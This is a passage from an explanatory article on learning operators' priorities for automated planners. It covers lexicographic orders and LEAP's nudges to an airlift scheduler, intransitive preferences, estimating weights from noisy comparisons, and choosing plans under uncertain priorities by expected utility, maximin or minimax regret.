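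Keeping several features at the same rank also avoids committing to a guess too early. In simulations with 15 features, Yaman, Walsh and colleagues compared voting with a program that picked any one order consistent with the answers so far. After two answers, the worst such order predicted only about 30% of new choices, worse than tossing a coin. Voting was better on average for any number of answers. An expert can also reduce the number of possible orders by first sorting the features into ranked groups. Nine features have more than 900,000 possible orders if some may be irrelevant, but only 646 if the expert sorts them into three groups of three.

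### What contradictory answers do to it

Yaman and colleagues state that CHARM is guaranteed to reach a correct result only if the answers contain no noise and no ties. A tie is a pair that the operator finds equally good but has to choose between. Neither version can handle noise, but the 2008 version could handle ties, because the features that decide these arbitrary choices are irrelevant and moving them to the bottom of the order does no harm.

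Even a careful operator can produce noise. An operator might accept three more flying hours to avoid an hour of lateness, and so choose plan 3 over plan 1, but on another mission accept an hour of lateness to save ten flying hours. Both choices make sense, but no strict order produces both. If CHARM gets only these two answers, it demotes flying hours after the first and lateness after the second, and repeats this until both are at rank 4, the lowest possible. Crew type and rest stops then rank highest, even though the operator was never asked about them.

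A program can instead look for the order that agrees with as many answers as possible. With four features it can try all 24 orders, but with many features the search becomes very slow. *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (Moussa and Liu, 2019) offers an exact method and a faster genetic algorithm, which came close to the exact results in the paper's tests.

Another way is to build errors into the model, as Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, do. In their model, a plan that is better by *d* on some feature counts as significantly better on it with probability

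1 / (1 + e^(−α(*d* − ε)))

where ε is the difference at which the operator starts to care and α is how consistently they apply it. If neither plan is significantly better, the next feature decides. For example, let flying hours come first, with ε at half an hour and α at 10. A saving of two hours then settles the matter almost every time, and a saving of five minutes passes the decision on to the next feature about 98% of the time. The program learns ε and α from the answers along with the order. It can also learn the features themselves, whereas CHARM needs someone to list them.

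### Steering a planner without rewriting it

The cargo mission comes from LEAP (Learning Expertise from Air-Mission Planners), the system in which Yaman and colleagues used CHARM. LEAP sits on top of an existing planner, the Global Mission Scheduler (GMS). *Global Mission Scheduling*, a project summary from the US military's transport command (USTRANSCOM), describes what appears to be the same software as a tool for Air Force airlift planners.

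LEAP asks an expert both to state priorities outright and to compare plans. The plans come from missions that the developers prepared with an expert's help, or from the operator's own work. CHARM turns the answers into an order of priorities. LEAP then has to make GMS produce plans that suit that order without changing GMS's code.

GMS first picks the stops between pick-up and delivery, using a standard route-finding search that minimises total time on the route. The search adds a time penalty for resting anywhere but a favoured base. GMS then schedules each landing and take-off around what the bases have available. It therefore favours short routes and good rest stops, regardless of the operator's preferences. LEAP counteracts this with what Yaman and colleagues call nudges, which are changes to the mission data that GMS receives or to its settings.

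| Feature | What LEAP changes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness | Requires landing by the due date, and allows six more hours each time no plan exists | Mission data |
| Crew type | Asks for the preferred crew, and switches to the other if no plan exists | Mission data |
| Rest stops | Shortens the delay at the best bases, so that they stand out more from the rest | Settings |
| Flying hours | Sets the delay at every stop to zero, so that flying time dominates | Settings |

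The first two nudges turn a preference into a hard constraint, which is relaxed if it would leave the planner with no plan to return. The lateness nudge is rather coarse, because once LEAP has allowed six hours of lateness, a plan that is one hour late passes just as one that is five hours late does.

The nudges for lateness and crew type can be combined with any others because they only add constraints. The nudges for rest stops and flying hours can't be combined with each other because both change the delays GMS counts at stops. Suppose GMS counts two hours for a stop at a good base and six at a poor one. The rest nudge might cut the good base's delay to zero, which widens the gap from four hours to six. The flying-hours nudge sets both delays to zero, which removes the gap. LEAP therefore uses at most three nudges at a time, and chooses between the rest and flying-hours nudges by which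 feature ranks higher. It then sorts the plans GMS returns by the full order, so the feature without a nudge can still affect which plan comes first, but not which plans GMS looks for.

### Tests with all 24 orders

Yaman and colleagues tested the nudges on five missions, using every possible order of the four features. For each combination of mission and order, they ran GMS without nudges and again with a nudge for the top feature only. They took up to ten of the best plans from each run, judged by that order, and ranked them together in one list.

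On three missions, LEAP found different plans from GMS. A LEAP plan always ranked first, and LEAP's plans never ranked worse than those of GMS. The advantage was clearest when flying hours were the top priority. When rest stops were the top priority, LEAP and GMS often tied for first, because GMS already favours good rest stops. The other two missions left so little freedom that the nudges changed nothing, except when flying hours were the top priority. That nudge removes delays from the search instead of adding a constraint, so it could still lead to new plans.

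These tests start from a known order and check whether LEAP can guide GMS towards it, so they don't show whether LEAP can learn an operator's order or how many questions that takes. Yaman and colleagues mention evaluations with experts in person but report only the automated tests, and their learning method assumes that experts answer consistently. Ranks also don't show the size of an improvement: a plan outranks its rival whether it saves two minutes of flying or ten hours.

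### When five minutes outweigh days

That last problem also showed up in the plans. In another test, Yaman and colleagues combined several nudges on one mission, picked because it allowed many different plans. For most orders, the combination found better plans than a single nudge did. But when flying hours came first and lateness second, the extra plans ranked lower. The top plans had slightly less flying time but were extremely late, because a strict order favors a plan that saves five minutes in the air even if cargo waits for days.

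A strict order causes trouble when the top feature is finely measured. Crew type has two levels, so plans often tie on it and the next feature decides between them, but flying times rarely tie to the minute, so the features below flying time would rarely matter. Kohli and Jedidi proved that a weighted sum can reproduce a strict order only if the smallest possible step on each feature is worth more than the largest possible changes in all lower features combined. With flying time first, one minute of it would have to be worth more than the longest possible delay, the worst stops and the wrong crew combined, and few operators can mean that when they say flying time comes first.

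The expert who worked with LEAP wanted an exception to the strict order. Flying time generally mattered more than lateness, but lateness should decide if saving less than half an hour in the air would delay the cargo by more than 24 hours. LEAP stores exceptions like this in what Yaman and colleagues call a trade-off tree. For each pair of plans, the tree checks up to four numbers: the shorter flying time, the smaller lateness, and the difference between the plans on each. Depending on the result, LEAP compares the plans by the full order or by the same order without its top feature. It handles only the top two features this way because conversations with the expert suggested that the most important trade-off was between them.

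LEAP builds the tree from the expert's corrections to a ranked list of plans. If the expert moves a plan with a worse flying time but less lateness above its rival, LEAP records both plans' flying times and lateness as an example of ignoring flying time. C4.5, a standard algorithm for learning decision trees, then looks for conditions that cover the examples. It can only place a threshold at a value that appears in those examples, so if the expert's corrections involved delays of 30 and 50 hours, C4.5 cannot set a threshold of 24.

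LEAP displays the tree and lets the expert type in the thresholds, rather than using more comparisons to narrow them down. Yaman and colleagues chose this because, in their experience, the expert already had a number in mind and a long series of questions to discover it would only be annoying. This is sensible for a rule that an expert already uses. It may work less well for a trade-off they have never thought about, given the errors that Huber and colleagues found when people set such values themselves.

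On the mission with the very late plans, a tree from a session with the expert moved to the top plans that better balanced flying time and lateness. Most of these plans came from the combined nudges, so the search had found good plans but the strict order had ranked them low.

### Preferences that go in circles

Exceptions have a price. Take the expert's rule and these four plans, which are alike in crew and stops:

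| Plan | Flying time | Hours late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 h 00 min | 60 |
| B | 40 h 24 min | 30 |
| C | 40 h 48 min | 0 |
| D | 40 h 27 min | 31 |

We first compare A, B and C, leaving D aside. A saves 24 minutes of flying time over B but is 30 hours later, so B wins on lateness. C beats B for the same reason. But A saves 48 minutes over C, which is more than half an hour, so A beats C on flying time. Each plan loses to one of the others, so the comparisons are no longer transitive and no ranking can match all three results.

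LEAP handles this by counting how many comparisons each plan wins and breaking ties with the original strict order. Here each plan wins once, so the strict order puts A first, even though it is 60 hours late. Adding a plan D that is worse than B on both measures changes the winner, even though nobody should choose D. D beats A and loses to B and C, so B and C now have two wins each, and B comes first because it has the shorter flying time.

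The thresholds in the model of Hüyük and colleagues can lead to the same kind of circle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, argued that people's habits can too. He gave the example of an employer who hires the more intelligent applicant, but treats IQ scores within three points as equal and then goes by experience. To see whether people do this, Tversky had students choose between gambles. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from 5 dollars to 4. From 18 students, he selected eight whose first answers suggested a circle and had them choose between every pair 20 times. Six of the eight preferred the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart, so their preferences formed a circle.

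The strength of that result has been disputed ever since. Tversky's statistical test showed significant circles for five of the eight, but in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in the test, and when they corrected it, only one was significant. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed the original data and four later versions of the experiment. A model that produces circles fitted best for two thirds of the participants whose choices their models could predict. For about a fifth of all participants, the best model was one in which people weigh every difference, including small ones.

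Tversky designed the gambles to elicit circular preferences, so these shares give little evidence of how often cargo planners would have them. They do show that an operator's circular answers need not be mistakes. CHARM cannot represent such answers, and LEAP's win count can produce a ranking from them only by contradicting at least one comparison that the operator may have meant.

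## Learning trade-offs from imperfect answers

A weighted sum lets a big enough gain on one feature make up for a loss on another, a trade-off that a strict order cannot represent. But learning weights takes more answers than learning an order, and some of those answers will be wrong.

### What a weighted sum assumes

For a plan *x* with features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the additive utility function is

*u*(*x*) = *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

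The cargo mission's utility function has this form, with weights of −*a* for hours late, −1 for flying hours and *r* for preferred rest stops.

Weighted sums are appealing partly because the software that searches for solutions can often optimise them but not more complicated functions, as Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*. A program can therefore learn the weights and give them to the planner as its new goal.

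In a weighted sum, trade-offs are constant, so the tenth hour of lateness matters as much as the first. That is wrong if cargo landing more than six hours late has to wait until morning. The sum also requires Keeney's condition of preferential independence. A programmer can fix both problems by adding features, such as "hours late beyond six" or "hours late with a tired crew". The function is still a weighted sum but has more weights to learn.

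The features also need a meaningful scale. Coding undesirable, reasonable and preferred stops as 0, 1 and 2 would make moving from undesirable to reasonable worth as much as moving from reasonable to preferred, so giving each step its own weight is safer. Units can matter too. Foschini and colleagues had to rescale their features because some had much larger values than others, which made learning unstable. For example, after each answer, a simple learning rule adds to the weights a small multiple of the difference between the chosen plan's features and the rejected plan's. If lateness is in hours and flying time is in minutes, picking plan 3 over plan 1 changes the weight on flying time 120 times as much as the weight on lateness, and pushes it towards a preference for long flights.

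### Each answer removes some of the possible weights

With the weight on flying hours fixed, each possible operator can be plotted as a point, with *a* on the horizontal axis and *r* on the vertical axis. Any two plans tie along a straight line, and operators on opposite sides of the line prefer different plans. The operator's two answers on the cargo mission gave *a* > 2 and *r* < 2*a* − 1, and each inequality describes one side of such a line. The second line slopes because plans 2 and 3 also differ in rest stops.

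| *a* | *r* | Plan 3 or plan 1? | Plan 3 or plan 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Choosing plan 3 over plan 2 rules out the third operator but not the fourth, who cares about rest just as much as the third does. The answer limits how large *r* can be for a given *a*, but sets no limit on *r* alone.

If both weights start between 0 and 10, the first answer removes 20% of the map and the second removes another 12%. The remaining area is the feasible set. With three unknown weights, the map becomes a solid and the lines become planes. The same geometry applies in higher dimensions when there are more weights.

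*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) presents an estimation method based on this picture. The feasible set is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, and the working estimate is its analytic centre, the point where the product of the distances to all the sides is largest. If *a* lies between 2 and 10, for example, the estimate is 6, because (*a* − 2)(10 − *a*) is largest there.

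### How one wrong answer excludes the truth

Suppose the operator's *a* is really 6, but they misread the screen and pick plan 1 over plan 3. The program removes every value above 2, including the right one, and no later answer can bring it back. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, describe how the estimate can then get no closer to the truth than the edge of the wrong region.

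Efficient questioning keeps later answers from exposing the slip, because the program chooses questions that split the feasible set, so either answer leaves some weights possible. Suppose the slip wrongly places *a* between 0 and 2. The next two questions might test whether *a* is above 1 and then above 1.5, and the operator truthfully answers yes to both. As the questions continue, the estimate settles just under 2. The planner will then accept an hour of lateness to save three flying hours, which this operator would never do.

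Even occasional slips can do damage. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is only 35%. In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 users who each chose among 1,000 options and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. One of the methods they tested treated every answer as certain. The last column below, which is not from their paper, shows the chance that a user gives that many answers without a mistake.

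| Features | Average number of questions | Found the user's best option | Chance of no wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 60% | 62% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 34% | 44% |
| 5 | 11.9 | 34% | 28% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 28% | 17% |

The method succeeded about as often as the users made no mistakes. The extra successes with five and six features probably came from mistakes that happened not to change the best option.

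These simulated users were as likely to get an easy question wrong as a hard one. Real operators probably make more of their mistakes on close calls, where a wrong answer does less harm. An operator whose *a* is 2.1 could easily pick plan 1, but the program would then rule out the true value by only a small margin.

### Treating answers as evidence

The logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, builds in this pattern of mistakes. The probability that the operator picks plan *x* over plan *y* is

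1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))))

where β, the sensitivity, is how closely choices follow utility. When two plans are equally good, each has a 50% chance. With β at 0.5 per flying hour, a plan that is better by the equivalent of one flying hour wins 62% of the time, one that is better by four wins 88%, and one that is better by ten wins 99%. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, note that the same model underlies the training of language models on human preferences.

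The program uses these probabilities in Bayesian updating to revise how likely each candidate set of weights is. Each set starts with a prior, its probability before the operator answers. The program multiplies each prior by the probability that an operator with those weights would give that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

Say that *a* is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 6, and β is 0.5. Plan 3 is better than plan 1 by *a* − 2 flying hours. After the operator chooses plan 3, the probabilities are:

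| *a* | Prior | Chance of choosing plan 3 | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.126 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.207 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.294 | 0.47 |

A hard cut would have ruled out the first value completely, whereas here it only becomes less likely. If β were 5 instead of 0.5, the first value's posterior would be 0.003, so a hard cut gives nearly the same result as Bayesian updating for an operator who almost never errs.

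The second answer, plan 3 over plan 2, shows how two weights become linked. Suppose *r* was equally likely to be 1 or 4 at the start. After both answers, the posterior probabilities are:

| | *r* = 1 | *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| *a* = 3 | 18.8% | 13.3% |
| *a* = 6 | 29.9% | 29.2% |

The overall chance that *r* is 4 has fallen only from 50% to 45%. But if the program later learned that *a* is 1, the chance would fall to 27%, because an operator who cares little about lateness and a lot about rest would probably have picked plan 2.

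When the operator whose *a* is 6 picks plan 1 by mistake, the posterior for 6 drops to 0.11. If the operator then accepts four more flying hours to avoid an hour of lateness on each of two later missions, the posteriors for 1, 3 and 6 become 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46, so the true value is already the most likely. This recovery depends on the mistakes being independent. If the operator misreads the same column every time, more answers will only raise the posterior for the wrong weights.

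Operators with an *a* of 3 and of 6 both prefer plan 3, but the answer raised only the probability of 6. The choice is easier for an operator with an *a* of 6, so under the logistic model that operator is more likely to answer correctly. If mistakes instead occurred at a flat rate of 10%, the posteriors would be 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47. Some of what the program learns therefore comes from its assumption about errors, which may be wrong.

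### Three ways to estimate the weights

Maximum likelihood is a third approach, between a hard cut and a full set of probabilities. It selects the single set of weights that makes the operator's answers most probable.

| | Polyhedral (hard cuts) | Bayesian | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A region and its centre | A probability for every set of weights | One set of weights |
| Effect of a wrong answer | Excludes the true weights | Makes the true weights less likely | Shifts the estimate |
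| With very few answers | Gives a rough estimate | Relies on the prior | Often has no finite estimate |

Defresne and colleagues chose maximum likelihood because it tolerates errors and takes little computation. The program adjusts the weights in small steps, and each answer counts in proportion to how surprising it is. An answer that had a 12% chance under the current weights counts more than twice as much as one that had a 62% chance. In tests on configuring a computer and planning a route, their method found better solutions with fewer questions than earlier methods. Those earlier methods used simple learning rules like the one above, so the result does not show that maximum likelihood beats Bayesian estimation.

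Maximum likelihood estimation can fail to give a finite estimate when there are few answers. After the operator chooses plan 3 over plan 1, an *a* of 6 makes that answer 88% likely and an *a* of 20 makes it 99.99% likely. Raising *a* always makes the answer more likely, so no finite value is best. Candès and Sur (2018) explain in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that there is no finite estimate if some set of weights fits every answer. If the answers were coin tosses, some weights would typically fit them all until there were about two answers per feature. More answers are needed when the operator's choices follow their priorities. According to *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024), the number required grows with the number of features multiplied by the strength of the signal, so a perfectly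 consistent operator is the hardest case for the method.

Toubia, Hauser and Simester note that marketing researchers usually get around this by pooling the answers of many respondents. A planner with one operator cannot do that. It can start from plausible weights and stop after a limited number of steps, but then the starting weights act as a prior. Defresne and colleagues start several sets of weights at random values around 1 and average the results.

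The 2007 simulations by Toubia and colleagues show how much it helps to allow for errors in the answers and to add a prior. Each simulated respondent answered eight questions about products with four features, each with four levels. The table compares four ways of estimating the weights when the program picked its questions by the original polyhedral method. It gives the typical error of each as a percentage of the average size of a weight.

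| Respondents | Hard cuts | Allowing for errors | Allowing for errors, with a prior | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less consistent, varied tastes | 78 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| Less consistent, similar tastes | 88 | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| More consistent, varied tastes | 68 | 61 | 53 | 50 |
| More consistent, similar tastes | 70 | 62 | 47 | 44 |

To allow for errors, the program considers each subset of the answers that might be the correct ones, finds the polyhedron for each subset, and combines the polyhedra. Eight answers have 256 subsets and sixteen have 65,536, so the program has to concentrate on the most probable subsets. Hierarchical Bayes estimates each person's weights together with the spread of weights across the population, so it also uses other respondents' answers.

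Allowing for errors in the answers helped most when respondents were less consistent, and the prior helped most when respondents were consistent and had similar tastes. However, the researchers built the prior from the population's true distribution, which would not be available in real use. The estimation errors were also large in every column. After eight questions, even the best estimate was off by 44% of an average weight.

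Bayesian methods can be nearly as fast as methods that treat answers as certain. In simulations by Escamocher and colleagues, the Bayesian method found the best option 97% to 100% of the time and took 2.6 to 5.5 seconds per question, compared with 3.4 to 4.1 seconds for the other method. An operator could tolerate either wait when the plans themselves take minutes to compute.

Escamocher and colleagues got the same accuracy in 0.04 seconds with a simpler method. Their program draws 4,000 random sets of weights and counts how many of the operator's answers each set contradicts. It keeps every set with at most two more contradictions than the best one, so a single wrong answer does not eliminate the true weights. It stops when all the remaining sets rank the same option first. Wrong answers do have to be fairly rare. In a test with four features, the method succeeded every time when 15% of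 answers were wrong, but only 88% of the time when 25% were.

### How many features a few answers can cover

The number of features limits all these methods. Narrowing one weight to a sixteenth of its range takes at least four comparisons, so three weights take at least 12, and the nine unknown weights of a ten-feature plan take at least 36. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer carries about half as much information, and these minimums rise to about 23 and 68.

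A planner can usually choose well without knowing every weight that precisely, but the number of questions still grows with the number of features. In simulations by Escamocher and colleagues, the methods that tolerated errors needed 11 or 12 questions with three features and between 28 and 36 with six. The number of options had little effect. With four features, going from 200 options to 1,000 added between one and two questions.

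People will also answer only so many questions before losing patience. Before Toubia, Hauser and Simester tried their method on 354 potential business school students, pretests indicated that people could comfortably answer 12 questions. By that standard, three features are manageable, but six are too many unless the program has other information to use. Additional questions also help less and less. In their simulations, going from 8 questions to 16 made the estimates about 25% more accurate, and going from 16 to 24 added about 12%.

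Features that rise and fall together make priorities even harder to learn. Suppose that on every available plan, each preferred stop adds exactly two hours of lateness. The choices then depend only on *r* − 2*a*, so an operator with *a* = 1 and *r* = 4 answers every question like one with *a* = 3 and *r* = 8. In a milder case, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) models travellers' priorities as a weighted sum and reports that correlations between the values made the weights harder to learn on a simulated road network.

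### Starting from what is already known

Prior knowledge can replace some answers. If records of similar operators suggested that *a* is 1, 3 or 6 with probabilities of 0.20, 0.33 and 0.47, the program would start with the probabilities it reached after one question in the earlier example. Since nobody prefers lateness, the program can also rule out all negative values of *a*. If an operator says that an hour of lateness matters more than preferred stops, the program can rule out every point on the map where *r* is greater than *a*.

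*Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) applies this idea in RINAO, a system that lets search-and-rescue teams tell a drone where to look. RINAO divides a map into cells and gives each one a value, a weighted sum of features. Six features come from map databases: roads, trails, structures, lakes, tree cover, and the streams and gullies where water flows. Each has full strength in the cells that contain it and weakens with distance. Operators can add features by sketching an area and giving an instruction such as "go west of the field".

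The operators mark points for the drone to visit or avoid and select the features that matter most, rather than comparing plans. RINAO applies the logistic formula to each marked point, with the cell's value in place of the difference between two plans. It also assumes a 10% chance that the operator meant the opposite, so no single point can change the odds between two sets of weights by more than a factor of nine.

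The priors depend on what the operator has already said:

| Feature | Starting weight | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Map feature the operator has not mentioned | 0 | 10 |
| Feature created by an instruction | 1.5 | 6 |
| Feature selected as a priority | 6 | 3 |

Selecting "trails" therefore has the same effect as marking many points. For a cell on a trail and far from everything else, a starting weight of 0 gives a 50% chance that the operator would want to visit it. A starting weight of 6 raises that chance to 90%, the maximum given the allowance for slips.

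Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, tried RINAO on a realistic scenario in which they searched for an overdue backpacker across 39 square kilometres of Colorado wilderness. Their input ranged from one expert's single instruction, two priorities and six points to another's nine instructions, ten priorities and 190 points. For comparison, Ray and colleagues had the experts draw the routes they would fly, and estimated weights from those routes with Abbeel and Ng's inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Both methods could use the sketched areas. RINAO took 1.74 seconds on average, compared with 13.97 for inverse reinforcement learning, and used 1.6% as many points.

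| Test of agreement with the expert | RINAO | Learning from routes | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features the expert listed unprompted, and their order | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Order of a given list of features | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Value of the expert's own best route | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Choices between pairs of routes | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Error in the value of 21 places (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

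RINAO did at least as well on every test, but only the first and last differences were statistically significant. The first difference is tiny, and the last is hard to interpret because the formula divides each error by the method's own uncertainty, so greater uncertainty improves the score. On the choices between routes, which are closest to what a planner has to predict, RINAO's predictions matched the experts' answers only 57% of the time, although experts could also answer that they were unsure.

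RINAO matched the older method with far less input, but neither matched the experts closely. The experts' effort probably fell by less than the 1.6% suggests, because a route drawn in one stroke counts as many points. Ray and colleagues also did not test RINAO without its priors, so some of the reduction in input may have come from asking for places instead of routes. The researchers had to supply the prior knowledge themselves, tuning the starting weights by hand with data from an earlier study and from pilot sessions.

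## Choosing a plan while priorities remain uncertain

Suppose an operator's answers show only that *a*, the weight on lateness in flying hours, lies between 2 and 10. The next mission has two valid plans with the same crew type and equally good rest stops:

| Plan | Hours late | Flying hours | Utility if *a* = 2 | Utility if *a* = 4 | Utility if *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
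| Y | 2 | 42 | −46 | −50 | −62 |

Plan X is better if *a* is more than 4, and plan Y is better if it is less. If the planner has to choose now, it needs a rule for acting on incomplete knowledge.

### Expected utility, maximin and minimax regret

The expected-utility rule gives each possible weight a probability and picks the plan with the highest average utility. When utility is a weighted sum, this gives the same result as using the average weight. If every value of *a* from 2 to 10 is equally likely, the average is 6, so the rule picks plan X, which has an average utility of −50, compared with −54 for the other plan.

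*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes this rule as potentially compelling when the probabilities are credible. Even then, the rule can leave some operators much worse off. Suppose records show that *a* is 3 for nine operators in ten and 10 for the tenth. The average is 3.7, so the rule picks plan Y. That leaves most operators better off by the equivalent of two flying hours but the tenth worse off by 12, and the same operator will keep losing on similar missions until another answer corrects the estimate. Boutilier and colleagues report that clients who used automated elicitation for procurement objected to this kind of risk and wanted a guarantee on how much money they might forgo, even if the odds of losing much were low.

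Maximin needs no probabilities. It picks the plan whose worst possible utility is highest, which is again plan X, at −50 against plan Y's −62. Since lateness never helps, the worst case is always *a* = 10, so maximin treats every operator as caring about punctuality as much as the answers allow. This can be far too cautious. If plan Y were instead one hour late and took 41 flying hours, its worst utility would be −51, and maximin would still pick plan X, by a margin of one flying hour. But an operator whose *a* is 2 would be seven flying hours better off with plan Y.

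Under maximin, an answer can also have no effect on the choice of plan. If the operator's next answer shows that *a* is at least 3, the worst case is still 10 and every plan keeps its score. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, points out that it can lead to the same decision whatever data a medical trial produces.

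Savage proposed minimax regret as an alternative. The largest regret of a plan *x* is

MR(*x*) = the largest value of *u*(*y*) − *u*(*x*), over all valid plans *y* and all utility functions *u* in the feasible set

and the rule picks the plan for which this number is smallest. Plan X does worst if *a* is 2, when plan Y would have been better by 4. Plan Y does worst if *a* is 10, when plan X would have been better by 12. Minimax regret therefore picks plan X, and no operator in the range can lose more than four flying hours by it. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, maximin looks only at how bad an outcome is, while minimax regret compares it with the best that was achievable in the same circumstances. In the example with the 41-hour plan, minimax regret picks that plan, whose largest regret is 1, over plan X, whose largest regret is 7.

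Minimax regret is still a cautious rule, because it ignores how likely each weight is. If 99 operators in 100 had an *a* of 3, it would still pick plan X over plan Y, leaving nearly everyone two flying hours worse off. Boutilier and colleagues defend it because ranges are much easier to obtain than believable probabilities for a wide variety of users, and because the largest regret is also an upper limit on the average loss, whatever the probabilities are.

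The result also depends on the unit of utility. An operator whose *a* is 2 thinks four flying hours are as bad as two hours of lateness, and one whose *a* is 10 thinks 12 flying hours are as bad as 1.2 hours of lateness. In hours of lateness, the largest regret is 2 for plan X and 1.2 for plan Y, so the same rule picks plan Y. A programmer therefore needs a unit that means roughly the same to every possible operator. Flying hours are a reasonable choice if they stand for money, since an hour in the air costs the same whoever plans it.

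### When another plan changes the choice

Suppose the planner now finds plan W, which waits for an aircraft based closer to the cargo. It delivers the cargo six hours late but needs only 24 flying hours.

| Plan | Hours late | Flying hours | Largest regret without W | Largest regret with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 50 | 4 | 14 |
| Y | 2 | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| W | 6 | 24 | – | 34 |

Minimax regret switches from plan X to plan Y, although nothing new is known about the operator and plan W is not chosen. No possible operator would rank plan Y first of the three, since plan W is best if *a* is below about 4.3 and plan X is best if it is above. Plan Y is chosen as a compromise because it is never disastrous.

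Many decision theorists regard this as a serious defect, since adding an option that nobody takes should not affect a choice between two others. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that such reversals are very common with minimax regret. Manski replies that breaking this principle is not enough reason to reject the rule. When minimax regret selects a single plan, no other plan is at least as good for every possible operator and better for some. The practical problem for a planner is that its choice can depend on which plans the search happened to find.

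Mixing plans can reduce the largest regret further. For a planner with only plans X and Y, a formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) gives a probability of 12/(4 + 12), or three quarters, for choosing X. The average regret is then 3 whether *a* is 2 or 10, compared with as much as 4 for always choosing X. This could make sense for a batch of similar flights, three quarters of which would follow plan X. It is harder to justify for a single mission, because the operator would have to explain a random choice.

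### Regret over a sequence of decisions

With three plans, a program can calculate every regret directly. Tasks with many steps and chance events are harder, because the planner has to choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) shows how to apply minimax regret to such tasks when the reward function is only partly known.

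In a Markov decision process, the task is always in one of a set of states, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. Let *r*(*s*, *c*) be the reward for taking action *c* in state *s*, and let *f*(*s*, *c*) be how often a policy is expected to do that, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is

the sum of *f*(*s*, *c*) × *r*(*s*, *c*) over all states and actions

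This is another weighted sum. The frequencies, which the program can calculate, act as the features, and the unknown rewards act as the weights.

Regan and Boutilier describe the calculation as a game against an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and then picks the feasible reward function that makes the policy look worst. The adversary must use one reward function for the whole task. If the program calculated regret separately for each step, the adversary could assume the operator cares mostly about punctuality at one stop and fuel at the next, which would exaggerate the regret.

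There are infinitely many feasible reward functions, so the program cannot check them all. It uses constraint generation, which builds up a short list of the ones that matter:

1. Find the policy whose largest regret is smallest, considering only the reward functions on the list.
2. Find the feasible reward function, on the list or not, that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the reward function to the list and go back to step 1.

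For plans X and Y, suppose the list starts with only *a* = 2. Step 1 picks plan Y, which has no regret at that value. Step 2 finds that *a* = 10 gives plan Y a regret of 12, so *a* = 10 joins the list. Step 1 now picks plan X, with a regret of 4. Step 2 finds no value of *a* that gives plan X a higher regret, so the program stops after checking two values of *a*.

The true minimax regret is at least the figure from step 1 and at most the figure from step 2, so the program can also stop early when the two figures are close. In tests, the gap shrank quickly at first. Step 2 was slow except on small problems, but a faster approximation kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%.

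### Are fifty questions few?

Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 randomly generated tasks. Each task had ten states and five actions, so it had 50 unknown rewards. The program started with an upper and a lower limit for each reward. It then asked yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward was at least a certain amount, using regret to choose which reward to ask about. A simulated user answered correctly from the true rewards.

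On average, the program found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. After fewer than 100, the largest possible regret was zero, which proved that the policy was optimal. Most of the uncertainty about the rewards remained, since their ranges still added up to 68% of their original length. The program had asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. Policies chosen by minimax regret were much closer to optimal than policies chosen by maximin.

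A second test, on sharing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations.

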